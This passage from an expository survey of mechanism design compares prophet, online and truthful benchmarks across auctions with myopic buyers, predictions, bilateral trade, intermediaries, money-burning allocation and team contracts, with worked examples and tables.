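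The opposite can happen with myopic buyers. Suppose the first buyer's signal s is uniform between 0 and 40 and equals that buyer's value, while the second buyer values the item at 2s − 20, or at 0 if that is negative. A decider who sees s on arrival knows both values and can always sell to the buyer with the higher value, so A = P = 25. That is the first buyer when s is below 20 and the second when it is above. But under that rule, a first buyer with a signal of 30 would report 15 to get the item. A truthful mechanism cannot make the first buyer less likely to win as s rises, and the best it can do is always sell to the second buyer, for an average of 22.5. Having both buyers present doesn't help, so S = O = 22.5, and private information causes the entire 10% loss.

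So S can be below P even when the aim is welfare and there is only one item. According to Mauras and colleagues, truthful mechanisms can achieve the best welfare only under a condition called single crossing, which roughly means that each signal affects its owner's value at least as much as anybody else's. In the example, s affects the second buyer's value twice as much as the first's.

### Guarantees for myopic buyers

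Even when buyers are myopic, their valuations need some restriction. If every signal is 0 or 2 with equal probability and a buyer's value is the product of all signals so far, values double until the first signal of 0, after which they are all 0, and the guarantee is again of order 1/n. Mauras and colleagues therefore assume that valuations are subadditive over signals, meaning that if the signals are split into two groups and the value is computed twice, with a different group set to zero each time, the two results add up to at least the original value. This excludes information that is valuable only in combination.

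A price of P/2 is no longer enough, because a signal that lifts the current buyer's value above the threshold may lift a later buyer's value much further. The remedy is to sell to a buyer only if two conditions hold:

1. The buyer's value is at least P/2.
2. No later buyer would already have a higher value on the signals seen so far.

This rule guarantees 1/4 of P when the seller sees the signals. It is not truthful in general, because a buyer with a higher signal can make a later buyer look better and so lose the item, as in the example with s = 30. Under single crossing this cannot happen, and the truthful guarantee is also 1/4 of P.

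Without single crossing, Mauras and colleagues use a mechanism that tosses a coin when the first buyer with a value of at least P/2 appears. On heads, that buyer gets the item for P/2. On tails, the seller turns the buyer away and later gives the item for free to the buyer who looks best on the signals seen so far. A buyer's signal affects the choice among later buyers only after that buyer has lost, so nobody gains by lying. This change lowers the guarantee from 1/4 to 1/8.

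| Setting, subadditive over signals | Signals visible | Truthful | Truthful, single crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distributions, far-sighted | order 1/n | order 1/n | order 1/n |
| Known distributions, myopic | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Random order, either type | 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18 | 1/(4e) ≈ 0.09 | 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18 |

Random order makes a constant guarantee possible for far-sighted buyers because the early arrivals give the seller a random sample of the signals that determine everyone's value. In both settings with a constant guarantee, requiring truthfulness halves the guarantee unless single crossing holds. These results do not show that the loss is unavoidable, since Mauras and colleagues do not claim that their constants are the best possible, and a better truthful mechanism could narrow the gap.

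### A prediction and two benchmarks

A seller who knows no distributions may still have a forecast, perhaps from a machine-learning model trained on past sales. In *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2023), the seller of one item has a prediction of the highest value. Buyers have private values, arrival times and departure times, and the values are matched at random to the pairs of arrival and departure times. The seller wants revenue that is high if the prediction is right and still acceptable if it is badly wrong.

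If the prediction is right, the benchmark for revenue is the highest value, which is what the prophet would collect. If it is wrong, the benchmark is the second-highest value, which is what a second-price auction would raise with all the buyers present.

Neither the highest value nor the second-highest works as a benchmark both when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. Without reliable information, no truthful auction can guarantee a positive fraction of the highest value in revenue, since one buyer's value may exceed all the others by any factor. Against that benchmark, every auction would therefore score zero when the prediction is wrong, whether cautious or reckless. The second-highest value is too low a target when the prediction is right, because a seller who knows the highest value can ask for it and may earn many times the second-highest.

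The second-highest value differs from S as defined for known distributions. With two uniform buyers it averages 1/3, while S is 5/12. Reaching S requires a minimum price, which a seller who does not know the distribution cannot choose reliably.

The auction has a parameter α between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the seller trusts the prediction. If no two buyers' stays overlap, it works as follows:

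1. Let the first (1 − α)/2 of the buyers go by and record their values.
2. Offer the next fraction α of the buyers the predicted price, or the highest value seen so far if that is greater.
3. Offer the remaining buyers the highest value seen so far.

If the prediction is right, the top buyer falls in the middle phase with probability α and pays their full value, so the auction guarantees a fraction α of the highest value. If the prediction is too high, nobody buys in the middle phase. The auction still earns the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder comes in the first two phases and the highest in the last, which for large n has probability

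(1 + α)/2 × (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α²)/4.

If the prediction is too low, it is enough for the second-highest bidder to arrive in the first phase and the highest bidder to arrive later, which has the same probability.

| Trust α | Prediction right: share of highest value | Prediction wrong: share of second-highest | Coin toss, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
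| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a seller who fully trusts the prediction with probability α and otherwise ignores it. That seller has the same guarantee when the prediction is right but a lower one when it is wrong. Balkanski and colleagues prove that their trade-off is the best possible within a broad family of auctions, though not among all truthful ones.

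When buyers' stays overlap, timing becomes a problem again. The price usually falls between the second and third phases, so a patient buyer would wait. To prevent this, the auction charges a second-phase winner the lower price if that buyer is still present in the third phase and could have won at that price by waiting. It also hands over the item only at the winner's stated departure, so a buyer who claims to leave later than they will gets it too late to use.

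For welfare, the same auction guarantees fractions α and (1 − α²)/4 of the highest value. One benchmark is enough here because a sale to the top buyer yields that full value at any price.

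## Trade between buyers and sellers who both hold private values

In the sales so far, the designer controlled the item. In a marketplace, it belongs to a seller, who also has a private value for it and may overstate that value to get a better price. With private values on both sides, a designer may have to give up worthwhile trades even when everyone is present at once. S can therefore fall below P even without sequential arrivals, and even if revenue doesn't matter.

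Suppose that a seller's item is worth s to the seller and b to a buyer. If it changes hands, the gain from trade is b − s, whatever the price. The prophet makes every trade with b > s, so P = E[max{b − s, 0}]. S is the highest average gain that a mechanism can reach under three conditions:

- **Truthfulness**, in the Bayesian sense.
- **Voluntary participation.** A trader who knows only their own value never expects to lose by taking part.
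- **Budget balance.** The mechanism pays the seller no more than it collects from the buyer. The weak version requires this on average, and the strong version requires the two payments to match every time.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, show that S is the same under either version of budget balance.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can meet these conditions and also make every worthwhile trade. They assumed that the two values are independent and spread without gaps over ranges that overlap. Without the overlap, the problem can disappear. For example, if every possible buyer values the item more than every possible seller does, any price in between works.

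The VCG mechanism gives both the buyer and the seller an incentive to report honestly, but it runs a deficit. It charges the buyer s, the lowest report that would still have won the item, and pays the seller b, the highest report at which the trade would still have happened. It therefore needs a subsidy of b − s, the entire gain from trade. In some markets a participation fee can reduce this deficit, but by the theorem it cannot remove it.

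### One buyer and one seller with uniform values

Let both values be uniform between 0 and 1. The difference t = b − s then has density 1 − t for t between 0 and 1, so P = ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6.

Virtual values can again be used to calculate the mechanism's budget. The buyer's virtual value is 2b − 1. The seller's virtual cost, here 2s, is s plus the extra that the mechanism must pay so that sellers with lower values report truthfully. The most money that a truthful mechanism can have left over is the expected value of 2b − 1 − 2s, counted as zero when there is no trade. For a mechanism that makes every worthwhile trade, this is 2 × 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same deficit as VCG's.

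A trade with a small difference t adds little gain and costs the budget most, so the designer should drop those trades first. If the mechanism trades only when b − s is at least d, the money left over is

(1 − d)²(4d − 1)/6,

which is zero at d = 1/4. So the best mechanism trades when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and S = ∫ t(1 − t) dt from 1/4 to 1, or 9/64. It gives up 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains.

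The random-offerer mechanism is simpler. It tosses a coin to choose one trader, who makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller with value s asks for (1 + s)/2, and a buyer with value b offers b/2. The average gain is 1/8 whoever makes the offer. Trading at a fixed price of 1/2 whenever both agree also gives an average gain of 1/8.

| Uniform values | Gains from trade | Share of P | Share of S |
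|---|---|---|---|
| First best, P | 1/6 | 1 | |
| Second best, S | 9/64 | 0.844 | 1 |
| Random-offerer | 1/8 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.750 | 0.889 |

The random-offerer mechanism loses a quarter of the gains from trade that the prophet achieves. Private information makes most of that loss unavoidable, but a better mechanism could recover the rest.

### Guarantees for the random-offerer mechanism

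For any independent distributions, the random-offerer mechanism earns at least half of S. Hartline gives a short proof, which he credits to Ilya Segal. The trader who makes the offer gets at least as much as they would in any other mechanism, including the second-best one. The bound follows because each trader makes the offer half the time and the gains from trade are the sum of what the two traders get. Hartline prefers S as a benchmark because it separates incentives from a designer's ignorance of the distributions.

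The bound of one half is tight. Suppose the buyer's value is always 1, and the seller accepts an offer of x with probability u/(1 − x), up to x = 1 − u, where acceptance is certain. Every offer in this range earns the buyer u in expectation, so the buyer may as well offer 0, which leaves most of the gains unrealised. A seller who makes the offer asks for 1 and always trades. The mechanism achieves a fraction 1/2 + 1/(2(1 + ln(1/u))) of S, which is 59% for u = 0.01 and tends to one half as u tends to 0. A fixed price of 1 would achieve all the gains in this market, so S = P and private information causes no loss.

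Liu and colleagues proved that S is always at least half of P, and that this bound is also tight. Since the random-offerer mechanism achieves at least half of S, it is guaranteed at least a quarter of P, though its true minimum may be higher. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) raised the guarantee to 1/e, or about 0.37, and Hartline's review of October 2026 gives the same figure.

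The proof uses the region of rank pairs for which trade is worthwhile, with buyers ranked from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest value up. It shrinks this region by a factor of e⁻ʰ in the buyer's direction and e⁻⁽¹⁻ʰ⁾ in the seller's, with h drawn at random between 0 and 1. The edges of the smaller region define prices that each trader could offer the other. If the seller makes the offer with probability 1 − h and the buyer with probability h, the offerer's average profit is exactly 1/e of the first-best gains. Traders who choose their own offers earn at least as much, and total gains are at least the offerer's profit.

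The exact constant for one buyer and one seller is still unknown. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) constructs markets in which the mechanism earns only about 0.437 of P, so the constant lies between 0.368 and 0.437.

The designer can run this mechanism without knowing the distributions, but the traders need to know them to choose good offers. If the designer knows them, it can ask the traders for their values and compute the offers itself, which makes the mechanism truthful. Hartline notes that a designer who knows no distributions, asks only for values and never runs a deficit cannot guarantee any fraction of S.

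### Why a fixed price looks better for welfare

Traders don't need to calculate anything when the price is fixed. In *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved that the best fixed price always achieves at least 0.738 of first-best welfare, and that no larger constant is possible. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently found the same number.

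For gains from trade, a fixed price guarantees no constant fraction. Hartline cites a family of markets, found by Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski, that shows this. For an example of the same kind, let the seller's value be at most x with probability eˣ⁻ʰ and the buyer's be at least x with probability e⁻ˣ, for x between 0 and h. Since b − s is the length of the stretch between s and b,

P = ∫₀ʰ Pr(s ≤ x) Pr(b ≥ x) dx = he⁻ʰ.

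No fixed price yields more than 2e⁻ʰ, so its share of P is at most 2/h, or 10% for h = 20. The worthwhile trades are spread evenly over the range of prices, and any one price allows only those near it. The random-offerer mechanism yields about 73% of P in the same market, because a seller asks for about 1 more than their own value and a buyer offers about 1 less, wherever in the range that value lies.

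This failure is harder to see when measuring welfare, because welfare includes what the item was already worth to the seller. If M is the seller's average value and G is the first-best gains from trade, first-best welfare is M + G, and a mechanism that never trades achieves M. Lin and colleagues worked out exactly what gains the best fixed price guarantees for every ratio G/M, and the welfare figures below follow from their result.

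| G/M | Guaranteed share of gains | Guaranteed share of welfare | Welfare share with no trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

As the possible gains shrink relative to M, the fixed price captures less of them and its welfare ratio rises towards 1. In the uniform market, the price of 1/2 achieves 94% of first-best welfare and 75% of the possible gains. Without any trade, welfare is 75% of first-best.

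S again depends on the conditions a mechanism must meet. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed that fixed prices, possibly random ones, are essentially the only mechanisms that are truthful in the strict sense, never leave a trader worse off and balance the budget exactly every time. Under those conditions S/P for gains can be arbitrarily close to zero, whereas under the Bayesian conditions it is at least one half. For welfare, 0.738 is also the ceiling for these stricter mechanisms. Dobzinski (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, exceeded this ceiling by letting the buyer make an offer subject to a minimum price. Lin and colleagues put the resulting guarantee at 0.746.

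### The second best with many traders

In a matching market, each of several buyers wants one item, each of several sellers has one, and only certain pairs can trade. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* extends the bilateral result to all such markets, showing that S is at least half of P, so private information alone never has to eliminate more than half of the gains. The bound also holds with further limits on which trades can happen together, as long as dropping a trade never breaks a limit.

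The bound is tight only because the class includes markets with one buyer and one seller. The loss can be much smaller when many traders compete. Hartline describes a 1992 mechanism by Preston McAfee that loses at most the least valuable of the k efficient trades, so it keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the first-best gains. The mechanism does not require any information about the distributions of traders' values.

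If a third party covers a deficit of up to 1% of the first-best gains, the worst-case share also rises, from 50% to at least 56.6%. A subsidy of up to 10% raises it to about 73.5%. The effect is smaller in the uniform market, where a 10% subsidy raises the share from 84% to 89%. Guaranteeing every worthwhile trade in every market requires a subsidy as large as the first-best gains.

### Buyers who arrive while sellers wait

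Braun and Kesselheim (2021), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Two-Sided Markets via Prophet Inequalities*, treat a seller who keeps an item as a buyer who comes first and buys it. Their benchmark is P for welfare, the average welfare of the best allocation, including the value of items that sellers keep. With one seller who values the item at s and one buyer who values it at b, P is E[max{s, b}], and a price of P/2 guarantees half of P by the same argument as for an ordinary sale. The seller decides whether to keep the item or offer it at that price, and the buyer then decides whether to buy.

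The method extends to many different items, each with its own seller, and to XOS buyers who arrive in any order. Fixed item prices guarantee half of P, and each buyer's payment goes straight to the sellers, so the budget balances exactly.

Some markets restrict which groups of buyers can be served together, for example through a quota for each region. Prices must then change as items sell, and a buyer's price may fall below the amount promised to a seller. In that case, Braun and Kesselheim's mechanism lowers its offer to the seller, who may refuse it. When the buyer pays more than the seller receives, the mechanism keeps the difference. Because the offer never rises, a seller gains nothing by waiting for a better one. For quotas and other matroid constraints, this mechanism also guarantees half of P. If it may not keep any money, the guarantee is one third of P, and the designer must choose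 the order of trades.

The worst case for the guarantee of one half is the earlier example with a seller who values the item at 0. A buyer whose value is certain arrives first, followed by one with a small chance of a very high value. If everyone is present at once, a second-price auction that gives its revenue to the seller still achieves P, so incentives cause none of the loss.

With one seller and one buyer, the opposite holds. The seller keeps the item until the buyer appears, so a decision-maker who sees the values loses nothing by waiting, and any loss comes from private information or a poor choice of mechanism. The results for one pair show that private information alone reduces welfare by at most about a quarter. With many sellers of identical items and buyers who each want one, it eliminates at most half of the gains from trade, and so at most half of welfare. Because nobody in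 that setting has to be served before the others arrive, this bound means that a mechanism could improve on the one-third guarantee, at least under Bayesian truthfulness.

### Buying before a buyer appears

An intermediary who must buy from each seller on arrival takes a larger risk. *Online trading as a secretary problem* (Koutsoupias and Lazos, 2018) studies an intermediary who meets n buyers and n sellers of identical items in random order, knows n but no distributions, and offers each trader a price. The paper defines two benchmarks, the best allocation regardless of order and a weaker one that allows an item to pass only from an earlier seller to a later buyer.

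For welfare, the fraction of the stronger benchmark that their mechanism achieves approaches 1 as n grows, with a shortfall of order n^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors. The mechanism observes an initial group of traders, buys stock from the sellers among them, and then uses the group's median value as the price for everyone else. To buy the initial stock while keeping sellers truthful, the intermediary can offer each seller the highest value among earlier sellers, a price that only a few will refuse.

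An intermediary who starts with no stock cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the benchmark's gains from trade. Suppose a seller with a value of 10 arrives first. If the only other trader is a buyer with a value of 10.01, the intermediary must buy from the seller to achieve any gain. But if the buyer's value is 9.99 and a slightly cheaper seller is still to come, buying now causes a loss. Knowing the first seller's value does not help, so private values do not cause this failure. If the intermediary and the benchmark each start with one free item, Koutsoupias and Lazos guarantee a constant fraction of the gains. That fraction is only about 1/1,000, but it rises when the best allocation involves many trades.

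Their model does not require the intermediary to break even. VCG would therefore achieve the first best if all traders were present at once, so S = P and O/S accounts for the whole loss. If the intermediary did have to break even, McAfee's mechanism would still limit the loss from incentives to 1/k of the gains with all traders present.

Knowing the distributions helps only in some markets. *Optimal Prophet Inequalities for Gain from Trade* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trader who sees each value on arrival with a prophet who knows all the values and their order in advance. Both must buy before selling. If all values come from one known distribution, the trader can guarantee half of the prophet's gains, and no more. If buyers and sellers have different distributions, the trader can't guarantee any positive fraction of those gains.

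An example adapted from *Trading Prophets* (2023) pairs a seller whose value is always 1 with the long-shot buyer, whose value is 1/ε with probability ε. If the seller comes first, buying the item for 1 and trying to resell it brings in 1 on average, for a gain of 0. The prophet buys only when the buyer's value will be 1/ε, and gains 1 − ε on average. For welfare, the same market gives a ratio close to the familiar one half. For gains from trade, then, A/P can be zero while S/P is never below one half. The reverse held for revenue from a single item.

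The uniform market shows both obstacles. Suppose the seller comes first and an item the intermediary buys but does not sell is worth nothing. A decider who sees each value on arrival buys whenever s is below 1/2, the buyer's average value, and then gives the buyer the item whatever b is, so A = 1/8. A truthful mechanism that must break even on average does best by offering the seller 2/9 and charging the buyer 1/3, which yields an expected gain from trade of 2/27.

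| Uniform values, seller first | Gains from trade |
|---|---|
| P | 0.167 |
| S | 0.141 |
| A | 0.125 |
| O | 0.074 |
| O/P | 0.444 |
| S/P, then O/S | 0.844, 0.527 |
| A/P, then O/A | 0.750, 0.593 |

Private values alone reduce the gains from trade by 16% and sequential arrival alone reduces them by 25%, but together they reduce them by 56%. Once the intermediary owns the item, giving it to the buyer is efficient whatever the buyer's value, but this raises no money to pay the seller. If the seller could keep the item until the buyer arrived, the order of arrival would not reduce the gains, and O would equal S.

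Repeated trade reduces the risk of being left with unsold stock. *Balanced Posted Prices in Stationary Two-Sided Markets* (Cohen, 2026) studies an intermediary who pays sellers and charges buyers the same fixed price. Buyers and sellers arrive at random at constant average rates, and the items never spoil. The benchmark is a prophet who knows every future arrival and has unlimited storage, but must buy each unit before selling it. This foresight gives the prophet no advantage in the long run over a designer who also has unlimited storage and controls trades directly.

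With room for C units, the intermediary is guaranteed C/(C + 1) of this benchmark, which is one half for a single unit and 90% for nine. The intermediary sets the price so that willing sellers and willing buyers arrive at the same rate. Every stock level from 0 to C is then equally likely, so a buyer finds the item in stock with probability C/(C + 1), and a seller finds room for another unit with the same probability. No policy can guarantee more, even when there is only one type of seller and one type of buyer, so that no values are private. The remaining loss comes from limited storage. Cohen assumes, however, that traders respond to the price and do not try to influence it.

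## Welfare when payments are wasted

Payments from buyers to sellers don't reduce ordinary welfare, but many services are rationed without money. People queue, fill in forms or travel to a distant office, and nobody benefits from the time this takes. *Multidimensional Bayesian Utility Maximization* (Goldner and Lundy, 2024) gives the example of medicines and vaccines, for which a price would be inequitable. Computer networks can delay a user's traffic or require a pointless computation before accepting a message. *Combinatorial Pen Testing (or Consumer Surplus of Deferred-Acceptance Auctions)* (Ganesh and Hartline, 2023) gives the example of blockchains, which may destroy much of the fee money so that whoever runs the auction for block space has no reason to rig it.

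The objective is consumer surplus, the value people get minus what they pay. P and A are the same as for ordinary welfare, because a designer who sees the values needs no payments. S and O can be much lower, because the payments needed to keep people truthful are subtracted from the total.

In computer science the problem goes back to Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*. Suppose two people want one clinic appointment, which they value at 10 and 8. A second-price auction run in waiting time gives it to the first person, who waits 8 units, so the surplus is 2. Tossing a coin yields 9 on average. If the values are 10 and 2, the auction yields 8 and the coin 6. The coin is better whenever the higher value is less than three times the lower. (All this assumes that the designer knows what an hour of waiting costs each person.)

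### What a truthful mechanism leaves to the buyers

Let x(v) be the probability that a buyer with value v gets the item, and U(v) the buyer's expected surplus. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount d could make the same report as before and gain an extra x(v)d. Truthfulness therefore requires surplus to grow at the rate x(v):

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

Averaging over a distribution F with density f, for values that start at 0, gives

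E[U(v)] = U(0) + E[x(v) × (1 − F(v))/f(v)].

The factor (1 − F)/f is the reciprocal of the hazard rate and equals the value minus the virtual value used earlier for revenue. Serving whoever has the highest factor would maximize surplus, but x(v) must never fall as v rises.

For one item and identically distributed buyers, Hartline and Roughgarden derive the best mechanism from the shape of the hazard rate:

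- If the hazard rate never falls, low values have the highest factors. The designer can't favour low values, and the best remaining choice is to ignore values and hold a free lottery.
- If the hazard rate never rises, high values have the highest factors, and a second-price auction is best.
- In other cases, the best mechanism sorts values into bands, favours higher bands and chooses at random within a band where the factor has been ironed.

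With two uniform buyers, the hazard rate rises, so S is 1/2, which a lottery achieves. The second-price auction achieves the full 2/3 when payments are transfers, but only 1/3 when they are wasted. A designer who meets the buyers in sequence can also achieve 1/2 by giving the item free to the first. For any number of identically distributed buyers whose hazard rate never falls, giving the item to the first arrival is as good as a lottery, so O = S.

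### Exponential values

Let n buyers have independent exponential values with mean 1. Then 1 − F(v) and f(v) both equal e⁻ᵛ, so the factor is 1 at every value. Adding up the surplus formula over all buyers gives

expected surplus = (sum of the Uᵢ(0)) + (probability that somebody gets the item).

Every truthful mechanism that always allocates the item and leaves a zero-value buyer with zero surplus therefore yields exactly 1. No truthful mechanism can do better without subsidies, because the item is allocated with probability at most 1 and a zero-value buyer can have positive surplus only if the designer pays them.

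When buyers' values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, those whose values exceed a price p exceed it by 1 on average, whatever p is, because the distribution is memoryless. A higher price selects buyers with higher values, but the higher payment wastes the entire gain. With four buyers, the winner of a second-price auction values the item at 2.08 on average and pays 1.08, which leaves welfare of 1. Giving the item to the first arrival for free yields the same average welfare.

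The prophet gets the highest value, which is the sum of the gaps between successive values, starting from 0. While k buyers have values above the current level, the gap to the next value averages 1/k. So

P = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n,

which grows like ln n. For A, the recursion from the stopping problem becomes J + e⁻ᴶ, where J is the expected result from the later buyers.

| Exponential buyers | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
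|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| A | 1.82 | 2.53 | 4.64 |
| S and O | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O/P | 0.480 | 0.341 | 0.193 |
| S/P, then O/S | 0.480, 1 | 0.341, 1 | 0.193, 1 |
| A/P, then O/A | 0.874, 0.549 | 0.863, 0.395 | 0.895, 0.215 |

With 100 buyers, the best online mechanism gets 19% of the prophet's result. If the loss is split using S, none of it comes from buyers arriving in sequence. Having all 100 buyers present at once would not help the designer, whose best option would still be to ignore their reports. Learning each buyer's value on arrival would raise the result from 1 to 4.64. The designer would then lose only about 11% of the prophet's result, because of not knowing who comes later.

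*Online Pen Testing* (Qiao and Valiant, 2022) uses the same example in a different problem. Someone wants the pen with the most ink left but can test a pen only by writing with it, which uses up ink. A test corresponds to a posted price. When the amounts of ink are exponentially distributed, the chosen pen has at most 1 unit left on average, even if the tester can go back to earlier pens.

### How large the gap can be

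Hartline and Roughgarden proved that the loss is never worse than logarithmic. For eight buyers with values v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v₈, their mechanism picks one of four lotteries at random:

| Who takes part | Winner's payment | Expected surplus is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Top buyer | v₂ | (v₁ − v₂)/2 |
| Top two | v₃ | (v₂ − v₃)/2 |
| Top four | v₅ | (v₃ − v₅)/2 |
| All eight | 0 | v₅/2 |

The bounds in the last column add up to v₁/2, so the average over the four lotteries is at least v₁/8. For n buyers, with n a power of 2, the guarantee is 1/(2(1 + log₂ n)) of the highest value. It holds for every list of values, so the designer doesn't need to know their distributions. A free lottery alone guarantees only 1/n of the highest value, so charging buyers can improve the guarantee even though some payments are wasted. With k identical items, n/k replaces n in the logarithm.

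Ganesh and Hartline tightened the bound for known distributions. For large n, S/P is at least about 1/ln n for any independent distributions and any limits on who can be served together, so the exponential example is asymptotically the worst case. Their proof starts with a single buyer whom the designer may serve with probability at most q, and shows that the best surplus is at least 1/(1 − ln q) of the best value. For an exponential buyer, a price of −ln q gives a value of q(1 − ln q) and a surplus of q, so the ratio is exactly 1/(1 − ln q).

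They also split the prophet ratio into S/P and O/S, as in the route through S here. They bound O/S using the same reduction as for revenue, replacing virtual values with surplus factors. O/S is therefore again at least 1/2 for one item in any order of arrival, and at least 1 − 1/e if the designer chooses the order.

The online loss can be positive when payments are wasted. In the earlier sale with a sure value of 1 followed by a long shot, a designer with both buyers present can give the item free to the second buyer if that buyer reports a positive value, and otherwise to the first. A buyer with a value of 0 gains nothing by lying, so S = P = 2 − ε, while the online designer still gets 1.

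Multiplying the two worst cases gives a guarantee of about 1/(2 ln n) for O/P, which is probably too pessimistic. When all buyers share one distribution, Ganesh and Hartline show directly that a single posted price secures at least 1/(Hₙ + 1) of P, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This is close to the best possible, because the exponential example rules out any guarantee above 1/Hₙ. They conjecture that the guarantee is also about 1/ln n, without the factor of 2, when the distributions differ.

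### A prediction of who, and a lower benchmark

*Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) studies how to allocate one item among n people who arrive in random order, with no known distributions. The first best is the highest value, v₁, and the gap between it and any implementable mechanism is of order log n in the worst case. A mechanism that achieves only a tiny fraction of v₁ may therefore be close to the best possible, but comparing it with v₁ would not show this.

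An alternative benchmark is the best lottery in hindsight. The lottery sets a price p, picks a winner at random from those with values above p, and charges the winner p. If the values are 10, 9, 1 and 1, a price of 1 leaves an average surplus of 8.5, compared with 5.25 for a free lottery and 1 for a price of 9.

This benchmark is a modified version of Hartline and Roughgarden's, which is the highest result on the actual values from any mechanism that is optimal for some common distribution. A mechanism that stays within a constant factor of their benchmark is also within that factor of the best mechanism for any common distribution, without knowing the distribution. Some of the mechanisms in their benchmark use two price levels, which can do better than one. With values of 10 and 4, the best one-price lottery is a free coin toss, worth 7. Offering a choice between the free toss and a certain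 win at a price of 2, which the buyer with a value of 4 has no reason to prefer, yields 8. Goldner and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as identical for one item, which this example contradicts, but Hartline and Roughgarden showed that one price always achieves at least half of their benchmark.

Without a prediction, the online mechanism works in three phases:

1. Record the values of the first 18% of arrivals and serve nobody.
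2. Until half of the people have arrived, offer the item at the highest recorded value.
3. Offer it to the rest at the price that would have made the best lottery among the first half.

The second phase covers cases where one value is much higher than the others, and the third covers cases where many people have similar values. The guarantee is 1/(625e), or about 1/1,700, of the best lottery. This factor is constant, but the analysis is loose, so it is not an estimate of typical performance.

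A prediction of the highest value helps with revenue but not with welfare when payments are wasted, even if the prediction is always right. Suppose 10,000 people have exponentially distributed values capped at 4.6. Somebody is almost certain to be at the cap, so telling the designer that the highest value is 4.6 adds almost no information. No truthful mechanism achieves average welfare, net of payments, of much more than 1. The designer could find a person at the cap by charging just under 4.6, but the payment would waste nearly all of that person's value.

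Knowing every value, but not who holds it, is still not enough to guarantee a constant fraction of v₁. Qiao and Valiant found that, with this information, the best guarantee for posted prices in random order is of order log log n/log n. The small improvement comes from gaps in the list of values. For example, if nobody still to come has a value between 5 and 7, but somebody has a value above 7, anyone who accepts a price of 5 gets a surplus of at least 2.

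A prediction of who has the highest value can let the designer identify that person without charging anything. In the model of Goldner and colleagues, the designer gets a yes-or-no signal as each person arrives. Giving the item free to the person with a "yes" achieves all of v₁ if the signal is right, but may achieve nothing if it is wrong. A designer who follows the signal with probability λ and otherwise runs the three phases guarantees λv₁ if the signal is right and (1 − λ)/1,700 of the best lottery if it is wrong.

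Since people tend to dislike random rules, the paper also covers deterministic versions. The better one follows the signal only during part of the second phase. With the longest window the theorem allows, it guarantees about 18% of v₁ when the signal is right and about 1/2,500 of the best lottery when it is wrong. Tossing a coin between the two plans gives the same 18% and a slightly better guarantee when the signal is wrong, about 1/2,100.

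### Several items

With several different items, whether a guarantee shrinks as the number of people grows again depends on the benchmark. Goldner and Lundy compare surplus with P when each of n people wants one of m items and all values come from one distribution. If there are at least as many items as people, each person can name a favourite, with ties settled by lot. This wastes no payments and guarantees 1 − 1/e of P. With more people than items, the best guarantee is of order 1/(1 + log(n/m)). The best mechanism must sometimes leave an item unallocated, because doing so can reduce wasted payments by more than the item is worth.

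Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility*, use S instead of P as the benchmark. For any number of people who each want one item and have independent values, they guarantee about 0.176 of S, or 0.316 if all the values come from one distribution. Each person chooses either from a list of prices or from a list of free lotteries. The lotteries recover the surplus a person could expect whatever their values turned out to be, and the prices recover the part that depends on unusually high values.

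Some organisations use an artificial currency instead. Business schools give students points to bid for courses, and the charity Feeding America gives food banks "shares" to bid for truckloads of food. This avoids wasting real resources, but bids from a fixed budget show only which items a person wants most, not how much they want them. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) proves that the better of this method and separate auctions with wasted payments achieves at least 0.263 of S when extra items add less and less value. Either method alone can achieve a vanishing fraction of S. With a single item, for example, everybody who wants it at all would bid their whole artificial budget, so the bids wouldn't identify the rare person with a very high value.

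## Hiring a team whose effort cannot be observed

In the settings so far, buyers and sellers hid what an item was worth to them. An employer may know what a job costs each worker but be unable to see whether anyone does it. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, and the usual remedy is to pay for results. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) surveys such contracts. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, adds workers who arrive one at a time.

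In their model, a project either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the employer, or fails, which is worth nothing. Worker i is available with a known probability, independently of the others, and effort costs that worker a known amount cᵢ. If the team T makes an effort, the project succeeds with probability f(T). When an available worker arrives, the employer offers them a share of the reward and cannot change it later. After all the available workers have arrived, they decide whether to make an effort. Their decisions form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own decision alone. If there are several equilibria, the model assumes the best one for the employer.

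### A prophet who still has to pay for effort

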